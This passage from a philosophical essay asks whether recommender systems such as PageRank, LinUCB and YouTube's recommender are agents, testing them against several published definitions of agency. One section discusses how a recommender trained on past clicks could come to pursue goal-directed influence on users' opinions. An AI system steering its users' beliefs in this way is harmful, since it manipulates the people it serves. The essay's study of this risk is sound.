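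By this test, Ringo was barely an agent, because its profiles were lists of ratings that users had typed in. The YouTube recommender was much more of one, because it reduced a viewer's history to a list of numbers that the viewer could neither read nor edit. But the test measures how opaque a program is to its users. If a company published a page for editing profiles, the recommender would still choose the same videos for anyone who never opened the page. Lanier would have accepted that, because he held that agents exist only in the user's imagination. Someone who wants to know what the software does has reason to use a different test, such as whether a recommender's output changes its later input, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the software.

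Lanier warned that an agent would have a "cartoon model" of a person's interests and show that person a cartoon version of the world, which would then reinforce the model. This can happen only if what the program shows affects what the person does next and the program then learns from it. Lanier denied that agents existed, but a year later Franklin and Graesser made the process he feared part of their definition of an agent.

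## Whether interaction, autonomy and adaptation are enough

Franklin and Graesser treated learning as optional, which is why an ordinary thermostat met their definition of an agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, made it a requirement. They gave three tests:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
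- Adaptability: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

A system's state is its condition at a given moment, such as which article is on display or whether the heating is on. A transition rule determines which state comes next. Autonomy here has the strong sense of acting without being prompted, so a vending machine would not count as autonomous.

Floridi and Sanders wanted to know whether software could be a source of good or evil, and they concluded that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They used the tests of interaction, autonomy and adaptation to decide first whether it is an agent at all.

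### Levels of abstraction

Whether a system passes these tests depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer attends to when describing it. Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013) compares this to Alan Turing's 1950 approach to machine intelligence. Turing specified what a judge could observe, a typed conversation, and what a machine had to do under those conditions, instead of trying to define intelligence.

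To show what each test adds, Floridi sorted examples by what a video camera would record in 30 seconds. A rock passes none of the tests. A postbox is only interactive. A pendulum is autonomous, because it keeps swinging with nobody touching it, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. Only Alice, an ordinary human being, passes all three. The results depend on the length of the recording, and the rock would count as interactive if the camera ran long enough to show erosion.

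Some of his classifications are hard to accept. He listed the solar system as autonomous and adaptable, but it isn't clear what rule it changes, whether over 30 seconds or any longer period. He listed the thermostat as adaptable but not autonomous, and a few pages later described a hospital thermostat as neither. The pendulum is a more useful example because it shows how easy the autonomy test is to pass.

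His most important example for recommenders is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play tic-tac-toe. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described it in 1961. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may have to move from. Each box holds beads that stand for the legal moves, and the operator picks one at random to choose Menace's move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead for each of those moves, and after a win, three.

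Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three possible openings: corner, edge and centre. Each opening then has a one-in-three chance. If Menace opens in the corner and wins, three corner beads are added, so the corner has 7 of the 15 beads and its chance rises to 47%. If Menace loses instead, one corner bead is removed, which leaves 3 of 11, or 27%. After enough games with these changes, Menace never loses.

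Floridi considered Menace at three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees it answer the opponent's moves in ways that the board alone doesn't determine, so it seems interactive and autonomous, but one game can't show any change in how it plays. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level Menace meets all three criteria, so it is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes and read the operating instructions sees one fixed procedure, which is to draw a bead, play the move, and add or remove beads at the end. At this level, what looked like a change of rule is only a change in the contents of the boxes, so Menace does not adapt and is not an agent.

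He thought the same applied to software. Users of modern programs usually can't read the code, so a level that hides it is appropriate for them. An e-mail filter that learns its owner's preferences is an agent to an owner who sees only which messages arrive and which get through. His examples of adaptive agents also include programs that learn what their users like to read, which are closely related to recommenders.

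The reasoning about Menace works for any program that learns. Let s be the program's state, x the input and θ the numbers it has learned. To someone who can't see θ, the program follows a rule

s′ = f(s, x)

and f changes over time. Someone who counts θ as part of the state sees a larger rule

(s′, θ′) = F(s, θ, x)

and F never changes, because it includes the instructions for updating θ. So no learning program adapts for an observer who sees everything and counts all of it as state. That is a choice about bookkeeping. It is the same choice that made Ringo hard to classify.

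Floridi also remarked that if a system stores its transition rules in a visible part of its state, adaptability "may follow from the other two conditions". That seems to conflict with his verdict on Menace, whose beads change as a result of its games and determine how it plays. The remark is more convincing than the verdict, because the beads still change how Menace plays when the boxes are open.

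### The five systems from outside and inside

A user of one of the five systems sees their own actions and what the system shows them over a few months. An engineer sees the code, the stored numbers, the logs and the schedule of jobs. Each cell in the table gives the user's answer and then the engineer's. The engineer treats each response or update as a single step and counts learned numbers as state, following the verdict on Menace.

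| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no | No / no |
| Ringo | Yes / yes | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| Twitter's feed | Yes / yes | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| LinUCB | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no | No / no |
| YouTube's recommender | Yes / yes | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |

Interactivity is easy to satisfy, since Floridi counted taking in or putting out a value as an example of it.

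Whether each of the five systems counts as autonomous depends on whether the observer is a user or an engineer. A person who repeats a search a month later may get a different order without having done anything to cause it, and Ringo's suggestions changed as strangers joined. The engineer can trace each change to a trigger, such as a new crawl, a batch of e-mail, another visitor's click or a training job. So "without a stimulus" tends to mean without a stimulus the observer can see.

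The engineer's "no" is also open to question. Menace counted as autonomous even with its boxes open, apparently because it draws beads at random. If random choice is enough, YouTube's recommender is autonomous to its engineers, because it made some of its choices at random. So is the part of Ringo that picked random artists for a new user's list. PageRank could count as autonomous for the same reason as the pendulum, because an engineer who watched every step of its calculation would see the values change repeatedly with no new input.

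From the user's point of view, PageRank fails the adaptability test because nothing a person searches for affects the formula. Ringo, Twitter's feed and YouTube's recommender pass because their suggestions follow what the person has rated, liked or watched. LinUCB updates itself after every response, but it fails too, because it learns about each article from everybody's clicks and one visitor's click hardly moves the estimate. An editor who could see which articles LinUCB featured and how many clicks they got, but not the code, would notice it adapting, just as someone who watched Menace's whole tournament, rather than a single game, would notice Menace adapting.

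Hiding the retraining matters most with YouTube. A viewer can't tell whether the suggestions changed because the deployed model responded to their latest clicks or because retraining changed its policy. They see one gradual adjustment to their taste. If YouTube had stopped retraining for good, the suggestions would still have followed each viewer's history, and viewers would still have called the system adaptive. The test is supposed to detect changes in the rule, so this is a serious flaw.

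The engineer's answer on adaptability isn't more trustworthy. Most engineers would say that LinUCB's policy changes with experience and point to the coefficients. They would be using a level in between, where the observer sees everything but treats the learned numbers as part of the policy. The method doesn't rule this level out. LinUCB adapts at this level, and so do Twitter's and YouTube's systems if their learning processes are included. PageRank does not. If random choice also counts as autonomy, YouTube's recommender is the only clear agent of the five.

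When Twitter published much of its code, anyone who read it could see more of the fixed procedure behind the feed. By the reasoning applied to Menace, the feed came closer to not being an agent for those readers, although it worked just as it had the day before. That seems to support Lanier's view that agents exist only in the user's imagination.

Floridi rejected that kind of conclusion. He argued that chemists who describe water by its composition don't make it H₂O only subjectively, because a level of abstraction depends on what an observer can really find in the system. But the comparison is imperfect, since water remains H₂O when a chemist looks more closely, while Menace stops being an agent when someone opens the boxes. Liquidity would be a better comparison, because the sea is liquid even though no single molecule in it is. Agency could likewise be a real feature of how a whole system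 behaves, even if a description of its parts leaves it out. This defence works only if the user's description picks out something in the system and not just the user's ignorance, so it fails for a recommender that no longer learns but that viewers would still call adaptive.

### Adding a goal

Floridi deliberately left goals out of the three tests. When critics objected that artificial agents have no goals, he replied that observers could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the features they look for, and that artificial agents would show it too. He preferred an account without goals because it also helps to explain the moral effects of groups and institutions.

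Adding goal-directedness as a fourth test makes a difference for the five systems. LinUCB passes it most clearly, because it keeps finding clicks when circumstances change. Suppose an article has had 10 clicks in 99 displays, which gives it an estimated click rate of 10%. If readers lose interest and the next 100 displays bring no clicks, the estimate falls to 5%, and other articles will probably have overtaken it by then. Twitter's feed and YouTube's recommender also pass, because they select for reactions across very different users, and retraining lets them catch up when tastes change.

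Ringo's suggestions often suited people, but it fails this test because it did nothing to keep them that way. If its predictions had become worse, it would have kept taking the same averages until Shardanand and Maes changed something. PageRank, which had already failed the adaptability test, fails this one too. Its calculation settles on the same values from different initial guesses, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever someone releases it, but PageRank has no means of correcting a bad ranking.

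With the fourth test, a user would still call only Twitter's feed and YouTube's recommender agents. LinUCB has the clearest goal of the five, but an individual visitor can't see it learn. Users also can't easily tell which goal a system has. A viewer may notice that YouTube keeps suggesting videos they end up watching, but that doesn't show whether the objective is clicks, viewing time or the viewer's satisfaction, because the same video often serves all three.

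### A thermostat that learns

It is possible to build a very simple device that passes all four tests. Take a thermostat that has to get a house to 20°C by 7:00 in the morning. It switches the heating on this many minutes early:

h × (20 − T)

T is the temperature indoors, and h is the thermostat's estimate of how many minutes the house needs for each degree. Every morning it measures the real figure, m, and moves its estimate halfway towards it:

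new h = h + ½(m − h)

Suppose h starts at 10 and the house is at 14°C. The heating comes on 60 minutes early, at 6:00. The house takes 90 minutes to warm up, so m is 15 and h rises to 12.5. If the house is at 14°C again the next day, the heating comes on at 5:45. The day after that, h is 13.75 and the heating starts about 82 minutes early.

Few people would think of this thermostat as an agent, yet it is interactive, because it responds to the temperature. To the people in the house it is also autonomous, because the heating comes on while they are asleep. It is adaptive in that its rule for switching on changes with experience, and it produces the same result in mild weather and in cold. An engineer would deny that it is autonomous or adaptive, but for the same reasons the engineer denied that YouTube's recommender is.

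Floridi wrote that a futuristic thermostat with the autonomy to regulate its own criteria for operation would be an agent. He said the same of SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. SmartPaint is an agent to an observer who monitors the vibrations and the electrical properties but doesn't know how the paint works. This is harder to accept than the thermostat, since the paint doesn't seem to learn anything. It responds to vibration, and the response looks like a new rule because the observer doesn't know the mechanism.

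Hiding a thermostat's mechanism probably wouldn't persuade people that it is an agent, because plenty of people have no idea what is inside one and still regard it as an appliance. This weakens one defense of the account, that people refuse to call the thermostat an agent because they know how it works and are therefore judging it at the engineer's level. That reasoning would also apply to Alice. A scientist who fully understood how her brain changes as she learns could describe a fixed procedure that updates the state of her neurons, and at that level she would not adapt either. Floridi's method allows that result, but it means that failing the tests at a detailed level can't distinguish a thermostat from a person.

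The thermostat may also seem too limited. It learns one number and can only turn the heating on or off, whereas YouTube's recommender chose from millions of videos. This is a difference of degree, which yes-or-no tests can't measure, so adding a fourth test to the three wouldn't help.

Floridi's later phrase "agency without intelligence" suggests a better reply to the objection that a thermostat understands nothing. On this view, understanding is a matter of intelligence, which agency doesn't require, so a recommender can be an agent without understanding the videos it selects. Floridi applied the idea to language models too, and van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* reports his claim that systems like ChatGPT are "intelligence-free" agents.

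van Lier disagrees that language models are free of intelligence, and also questions whether they are agents. She wants AI researchers to use "agent" more narrowly, for something that can act autonomously and that things can be "up to". The learning thermostat would presumably not qualify, because the temperature of the house is up to the people who set it. YouTube's recommender is a harder case. No person decided which video to suggest to a particular viewer, but people at Google decided what would count as a reward.

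"Agency without intelligence" is a consistent position, and it answers the objection that these devices are too stupid to be agents. But the tests of interaction, autonomy and adaptation put YouTube's recommender in the same class as a well-designed thermostat, so they don't identify anything distinctive about recommenders. Anyone who thinks the recommender was an agent and the thermostat is not needs a further reason, and requiring agents to have a goal doesn't distinguish the two.

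### What the program can change

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) used levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compared the user's level with the designer's and asked whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They described artificial agents as controlled by tables that can be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

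A program with an unmodifiable table may resemble a person to its user, but its designer can see the difference. Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argued that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even when the program has a fully modifiable table, can learn, has a kind of intentionality and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

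A table here is a list of what to do in each situation. The deployed version of YouTube's recommender could not modify its table, because it could not change its own policy between releases. LinUCB could, because it revised its coefficients after every response, and so could the learning processes at Twitter and YouTube. But none of the five could modify everything. LinUCB could not pursue anything other than clicks or change the constant α, which sets how much it explores, and YouTube's learner could not rewrite its reward. Grodzinsky and colleagues held the designer responsible even for an agent that could modify everything, so all five are easier cases for holding the designer responsible.

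A test based on what a program can change has an advantage over one based on what an observer can see, because its result doesn't depend on who is looking. If Yahoo had published LinUCB's code, for example, that wouldn't have changed whether LinUCB could revise its coefficients.

Floridi and Sanders can fairly reply that they never denied the point about responsibility. They separated being the source of a good or evil action from being responsible for it, so a program can be an agent in their sense even if its designer takes all the blame. In his book, Floridi discussed armed robots that the US army sent to Iraq in 2007 and asked whether such machines could be "accountable (mind, not responsible)" for foreseeable disasters. He also wanted people to examine the robots' design and safety measures, and perhaps conclude that nobody should have built the machines.

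The disagreement is over which level of abstraction should determine whether a program is a moral agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that the designer's view can show that a program is not a moral agent even if users can't tell. Floridi thought that a level that hides the code is appropriate for people who can't access it. The designer's level is surely the right one for deciding who is responsible, because otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility by keeping its code secret.

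### Autonomy and maintenance

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, objects to the autonomy condition. He mainly criticizes the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who reserve moral autonomy for people and distinguish it from autonomy in an engineering sense, the ability to operate independently of human control. Tollon argues that even the engineering sense is out of place in discussions of how AI systems are designed.

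Tollon takes the argument from Richard Alterman, who distinguished a "getting ready" stage, when people prepare a system, from a "running" stage, when it works by itself. Only the running stage is supposed to be autonomous. But when the system hits an error, people have to take it back to the first stage, fix it and restart it. As this cycle repeats, the system's intelligence comes to depend on both stages, and it becomes unclear where the autonomous part begins. Tollon suggests asking instead how the system's behaviour might be independent of its designers.

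Recommenders fit this description even better than his example does, because their developers change them even when nothing has gone wrong. YouTube routinely replaced its recommender with new versions, and Twitter's engineers kept adjusting the weights in the feed's formula.

The argument shows that these systems depended on people over a period of months, but not that anyone controlled them in the meantime. No engineer was choosing videos for a particular viewer on a given evening, even if an update was due the next week. People also go back for training and medical treatment without losing their autonomy in between. Tollon's view is compatible with this, since he allows that "autonomy" may be an apt word for describing a system, though not for its design.

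Floridi and Sanders can also reply that their test for autonomy doesn't mention human control. A pendulum passes it even though someone built the pendulum and gave it a push. Tollon begins with a similar definition, in which an autonomous thing changes state without an external influence directly causing the change, but his argument is about independence from human control, which is a different property.

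Floridi did give grounds for the objection, though, by writing that autonomy makes an agent partly independent of the people who build it. He also said that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were only indirectly responsible for its win. Tollon's argument counts against that claim, because the programmers' preparation was part of whatever skill Deep Blue had.

Tollon agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a machine can be autonomous without being responsible. He imagines a military drone that flies to a location a person has programmed into it and kills civilians there. The drone acts autonomously from take-off, but a person made the mistake. He adds that inferring the drone's responsibility directly from its autonomy skips the question of whether it can adapt.

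## Whether the agent is the learning process or the deployed ranker

Viewers can't easily tell whether a recommender is still learning. To find out, someone would have to change the effect of its recommendations and see whether it began to recommend something else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of agency based on tests of this kind, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

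A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

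pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. When an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

An ordinary causal diagram of this has three nodes: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each affects the next. Kenton and colleagues gave every node a partner, a "mechanism node", which stands for the rule that determines it. The mechanism of the position is the iciness, p, and the mechanism of getting the cheese is the cheese's location, q. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy. Since the policy depends on p and q, arrows run from those two mechanisms back to the policy, against the direction of cause and effect in the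 original diagram. An experimenter can use these backward arrows to identify decisions and goals:

1. Change one node while holding all the others fixed, and draw an arrow to any node that responds.
2. Take an arrow that runs from a variable's mechanism to a policy, and stop that variable from affecting anything else. If the policy still responds to the mechanism, the variable matters for its own sake.
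3. Now stop the choice itself from affecting anything. If the policy still responds, the response had nothing to do with the consequences of the choice, and the arrow doesn't count.
4. An arrow that passes both checks connects a goal to a decision.

The mouse's position fails at step 2, because the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. The position is therefore only a means. The cheese passes both checks, so it is the goal.

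Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents have to choose optimally, and the experimenter has to be able to set every mechanism and let the agents know about the change. Nobody could do all of that on a live platform. In an online discussion of the paper's summary, also titled *Discovering Agents*, a co-author said that what mattered most was that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this grounds people's thinking about agency.

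### Thermostats and policies that no longer learn

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

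Kenton and colleagues treated reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They admitted that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but considered it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

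Whether a system passes can depend on which change the experimenter makes. If the heater became weaker, the thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up would start it earlier, adapting without help from its designers. But if the heater began to cool the house, this thermostat would fail just as an ordinary one does, because its formula assumes that running the heater makes the house warmer.

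### When item B loses its advantage

The two-round example can be adapted to test recommenders. In it, item B beat item A by 0.23 expected clicks to 0.20, only because seeing B raised the chance of a click in the next round to 0.15. If seeing B raises that chance only to 0.11, B's total falls to 0.08 + 0.11 = 0.19, and A becomes the better choice at 0.20. This changes B's effect on the user but not how attractive either item is at first sight. A system that was showing B for the sake of later clicks should switch to A.

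Of the five systems, only YouTube's recommender could have been showing B for that reason, assuming both rounds fall within the hours over which it added up rewards. Its deployed model would keep showing B after the change, because its policy is fixed. The learning process would eventually correct this. With only two items, its training formula pushes the policy towards B in proportion to the difference between their rewards. That difference has gone from +0.03 to −0.01, so the push reverses and is a third as strong.

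The correction would take about 14,000 displays of each item, the number at which a difference of 0.01 clicks equals two standard errors. No single viewer could supply that many, but a large platform could collect them quickly.

Twitter's feed and LinUCB would have been showing A all along, so the drop in B's later effect would not change what they show. They would switch to B if A became less attractive at first sight. Suppose B's later effect stays at its new, lower level and the share of users who click on A falls from 10% to 6%. B is then better both immediately, by 0.08 to 0.06, and over two rounds, by 0.19 to 0.16.

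| System | B's later effect shrinks | Fewer users click on A at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | No response | No response |
| Ringo | No response | No response |
| Twitter's feed | Keeps showing A | Switches to B after retraining |
| LinUCB | Keeps showing A | Switches to B as it learns |
| YouTube's recommender | Switches from B to A after retraining | Switches from A to B after retraining |

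Without learning, none of the systems would switch in either case. If the estimates from the learning bucket stopped arriving, this would also be true of the copy of LinUCB that would have served most of Yahoo's visitors.

A myopic learner can therefore be an agent with respect to present clicks but not future ones. LinUCB is the clearest case. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues analysed a simple bandit over two rounds, where the second choice depends on the first choice and its reward. When they merged the rounds into one diagram, an arrow ran from the mechanism of the reward to the bandit's policy and passed both checks, so the choice was a decision and the reward was its goal. LinUCB's reward is a click on the article it is showing. No such arrow runs to its policy from the article's effect on the visitor's later behaviour, because LinUCB would make the same choice whatever that effect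 was.

PageRank and Ringo don't count clicks, but both respond to other things people do. If people began to link to different pages, PageRank's order would change at the next crawl. This response fails at step 3, because the order would change in the same way even if nobody saw it. But if users began to dislike an artist that Ringo suggested and gave low ratings, Ringo would predict lower ratings for people with similar tastes and suggest the artist less. So Ringo is an agent with respect to ratings, provided that the stored ratings count as part of its policy.

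### A frozen model that switches anyway

Kenton and colleagues said only that frozen policies are not agents "in general", and the qualification matters for recommenders. Suppose B raises later clicks to 0.15 for some viewers and 0.11 for others, and viewers' histories reveal which group they belong to. A policy trained on both groups could learn to show B to the first and A to the second. If the audience then drifted from the first group into the second, the deployed model would switch from B to A without retraining.

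It could do this only because its training data contained both kinds of viewer. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after deployment, says more generally that policies trained in advance are limited to the conditions covered in training. If B began to have an effect that no earlier viewer had shown, such as making people stop watching altogether, the frozen model would have no learned response to it. So the deployed ranker can have some of the flexibility that the causal test is meant to detect, but all of it comes from earlier learning.

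### Learning from past clicks

Kenton and colleagues also discussed a recommender, and their analysis complicates the claim that myopic systems are indifferent to their effects on users. One of those colleagues, Tom Everitt, had considered a safety proposal with others in 2021. Under the proposal, a recommender would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks, so it would supposedly gain nothing by changing those opinions.

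Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this may not work if the model is built from records of past clicks, as is common, because the people in those records had already reacted to what they were shown. If recommendations began to affect people differently, the records would change, and so would the model and the policy built from them. The policy would then adapt to how people are influenced, which Kenton and colleagues interpreted as goal-directed influence on them.

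Twitter's feed learned from records of this kind. Whether that directed it at future clicks depends on which clicks the records credit to each item. If they credit B only with clicks on B, a model trained on them will learn a value of 0.08 for B, whatever B does to the user afterwards. If they credit B with all the clicks in both rounds, the model will learn 0.23 before the change and 0.19 after it. Sorting by its predictions will then favour B at first and A later, though the software never plans ahead. Twitter's models predicted reactions to the post itself, so their records were of the first kind. A post's influence on a reader could raise its score only if that influence took effect before the reader reacted.

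### The intentional stance

Under the causal test, the learning process is usually the agent and the deployed ranker is its product. The deployed ranker more readily counts as an agent under an older idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. One, the "physical stance", is to work from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Another, the "intentional stance", is to treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever would satisfy its desires given its beliefs. On Dennett's view, people are justified in describing a system this way when doing so helps them predict it.

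Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

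G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation was that the triangle had one of the balloons as its goal, and the device explanation was that it followed a rule that set its next move from its last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon it could have reached in 36,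 because simple reactions would have been unlikely to get it there at all. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device, though an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge" because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They considered the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a much clearer case for the intentional stance. Without search, the network only reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

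By the same reasoning, the intentional stance suits YouTube's deployed recommender even though it is frozen. Its network is also a huge list of numbers, while "it wants people to keep watching" is a short description. Twitter's feed is similar, because its scoring formula is simple but the models that supply the probabilities are not. PageRank and Ringo are devices, since their formulas fit on a line and talk of goals would add nothing. LinUCB is closer to the borderline, because its formula and its goal are both short.

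These results are less secure than the ones for the triangle. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. In those gridworlds, the observer knows the map and can work out the best route to each balloon. To predict YouTube's choices from its goal, an observer would also have to know what each viewer is likely to watch, which is most of what the network had to learn. Without that knowledge, an observer could predict the general kind of video recommended, but rarely the specific one.

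### Objections to judging by behaviour

Kenton and colleagues raised two objections to Orseau and colleagues' method. One is that it can't tell agents from devices when there are only a few possible behaviours. For example, if a recommender always shows B, the description "Show B" is already as short as it can be, so mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

The other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accident for agency, as with the rock in the pipe. For example, an editor might pin B to the top of a page because a friend made it. While B brings in the most clicks, the page behaves exactly like a recommender that has learned to show B. The two behave differently only when B's effect later shrinks and the recommender's learning process switches to A. An observer who never sees such a change cannot tell them apart.

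In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo proved that any policy without randomness is the single best policy for some goal in some environment. PageRank's ordering is therefore optimal for some goal. They doubted that asking whether behaviour is optimal for some task can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they require more than the existence of a goal, because a contrived goal that takes as long to state as the behaviour itself doesn't help predict it. But the result then depends on which goals the observer considers simple or likely. Orseau and colleagues accepted this and called the probability subjective.

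*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper that proposed the causal definition, returns to Dennett's idea. It proposes scoring a system by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a goal. A policy can score high whether or not it is still learning.

The two approaches differ most just after a change. When B's later effect shrinks, someone who takes the intentional stance towards YouTube's deployed model will expect it to switch to A, and will be wrong until the next version goes live. So the stance works for the deployed model only while conditions resemble those in its training data. The stance is still useful, because most evenings on YouTube resemble the ones before, but this limit suggests that the learning process explains why the goal-based predictions succeed.

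### Choosing a frame

Whether YouTube's recommender is an agent now seems to depend on what counts as the recommender. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued that the same is true of every system. In their account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. They argued that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these four conditions, and they called the set of choices a "reference frame".

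The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity. In software, one can likewise draw the agent's boundary around a whole neural network, or around only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. At YouTube, the boundary could enclose only the deployed model, or also include the separate ranking model or the learning process.

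Abel and colleagues illustrated the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. An observer needs a causal model to tell such cases apart, and the result depends on which variables the model includes. They took this point from Kenton and colleagues, who had illustrated it with a thermometer that a workshop builds from a designer's blueprint and that gives right or wrong readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer itself becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the goal if the readings are left out. Kenton and colleagues found none of these descriptions unreasonable.

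Whether a system has a goal also depends on what the observer counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. An observer therefore needs some principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out trivial ones. Adaptation depends on the observer too, since a policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if every change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

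Abel and colleagues overstated their case when they called these choices arbitrary. Two people who draw the boundary around different parts of YouTube are asking about different things, so it isn't surprising that their answers differ. Abel and colleagues acknowledged that the boundary may seem a special case for this reason, but said their argument didn't rest on it alone. Once the choices are made, the answer is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on who is looking. A change in B's later effect produces a switch when the boundary is drawn around the learning process, but generally not when it is drawn around the deployed model.

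The choice also depends partly on what someone wants to know. The deployed model is enough to predict what a viewer will see tonight, but predicting how the site will affect its audience over a year requires including the learning process. Abel and colleagues did not settle how to choose a frame, though they mentioned predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. They presented their argument as philosophical and left a formal definition of a frame for later work.

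### Where the creation process ends

Including the learning process in the agent raises the harder problem of what else to include. The thermostat counted as an agent only when its designers were included, and recommenders have designers too. If the agent at YouTube includes everything that would have led to a different policy, it seems to include the engineers who chose the reward, and perhaps the company that employs them.

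Roman Leventov, commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*, thought most readers would find it strange to count a system together with its creation process as an agent, because they think of agents as physical things. A co-author of the paper accepted the consequences of counting agents this way. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, the co-author wrote, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The co-author contrasted these cases with "proper agents" like humans, who are agents in themselves because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

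If inherited agency counts, it is hard to know where to stop tracing it back. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that an act has to begin within the agent, because explaining it by something outside leads to an endless series of little agents, each directing the next. For a thermostat, the series leads back to its designers and then to evolution. But requiring acts to begin within the agent looks too strict for recommenders, because the requests they act on and the data they train on come from outside.

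Kenton and colleagues' procedure suggests a better place to draw the agent's boundary. Its first step is to change one thing while holding everything else fixed, which can include what the engineers do. Suppose the engineers leave the code, the reward and the release schedule as they are, and B's later effect shrinks. YouTube's learning process would still move towards A, and the next scheduled release would put the new policy into service. LinUCB would likewise adjust to a fall in clicks on A without anyone at Yahoo intervening. PageRank's weights would stay the same, because only people changed them, and the ordinary thermostat would not change either. By this test, the two learning processes are agents in their own right, while PageRank and the thermostat are at most parts of larger agents.

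The release schedule is the weak point because, if a person has to approve each new version, the result depends on whether holding that person fixed means that every version goes live or that none does. *Position* draws a related distinction. When people decide when to retrain a system, their knowledge limits when and how it changes, whereas a system with retraining built into its operation determines the timing from what it has observed. LinUCB is the second kind. YouTube's learner trained continuously but had no control over when its new policies reached viewers, so it falls somewhere between the two.

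The learning process could be an agent even if the engineers are agents too. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organised group can be made up of agents and be capable of agency itself. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in a common design for reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions guided by a "critic" that learns to predict rewards. A detailed diagram of the system shows two agents with different goals and a coarser diagram shows one, and both diagrams are accurate.

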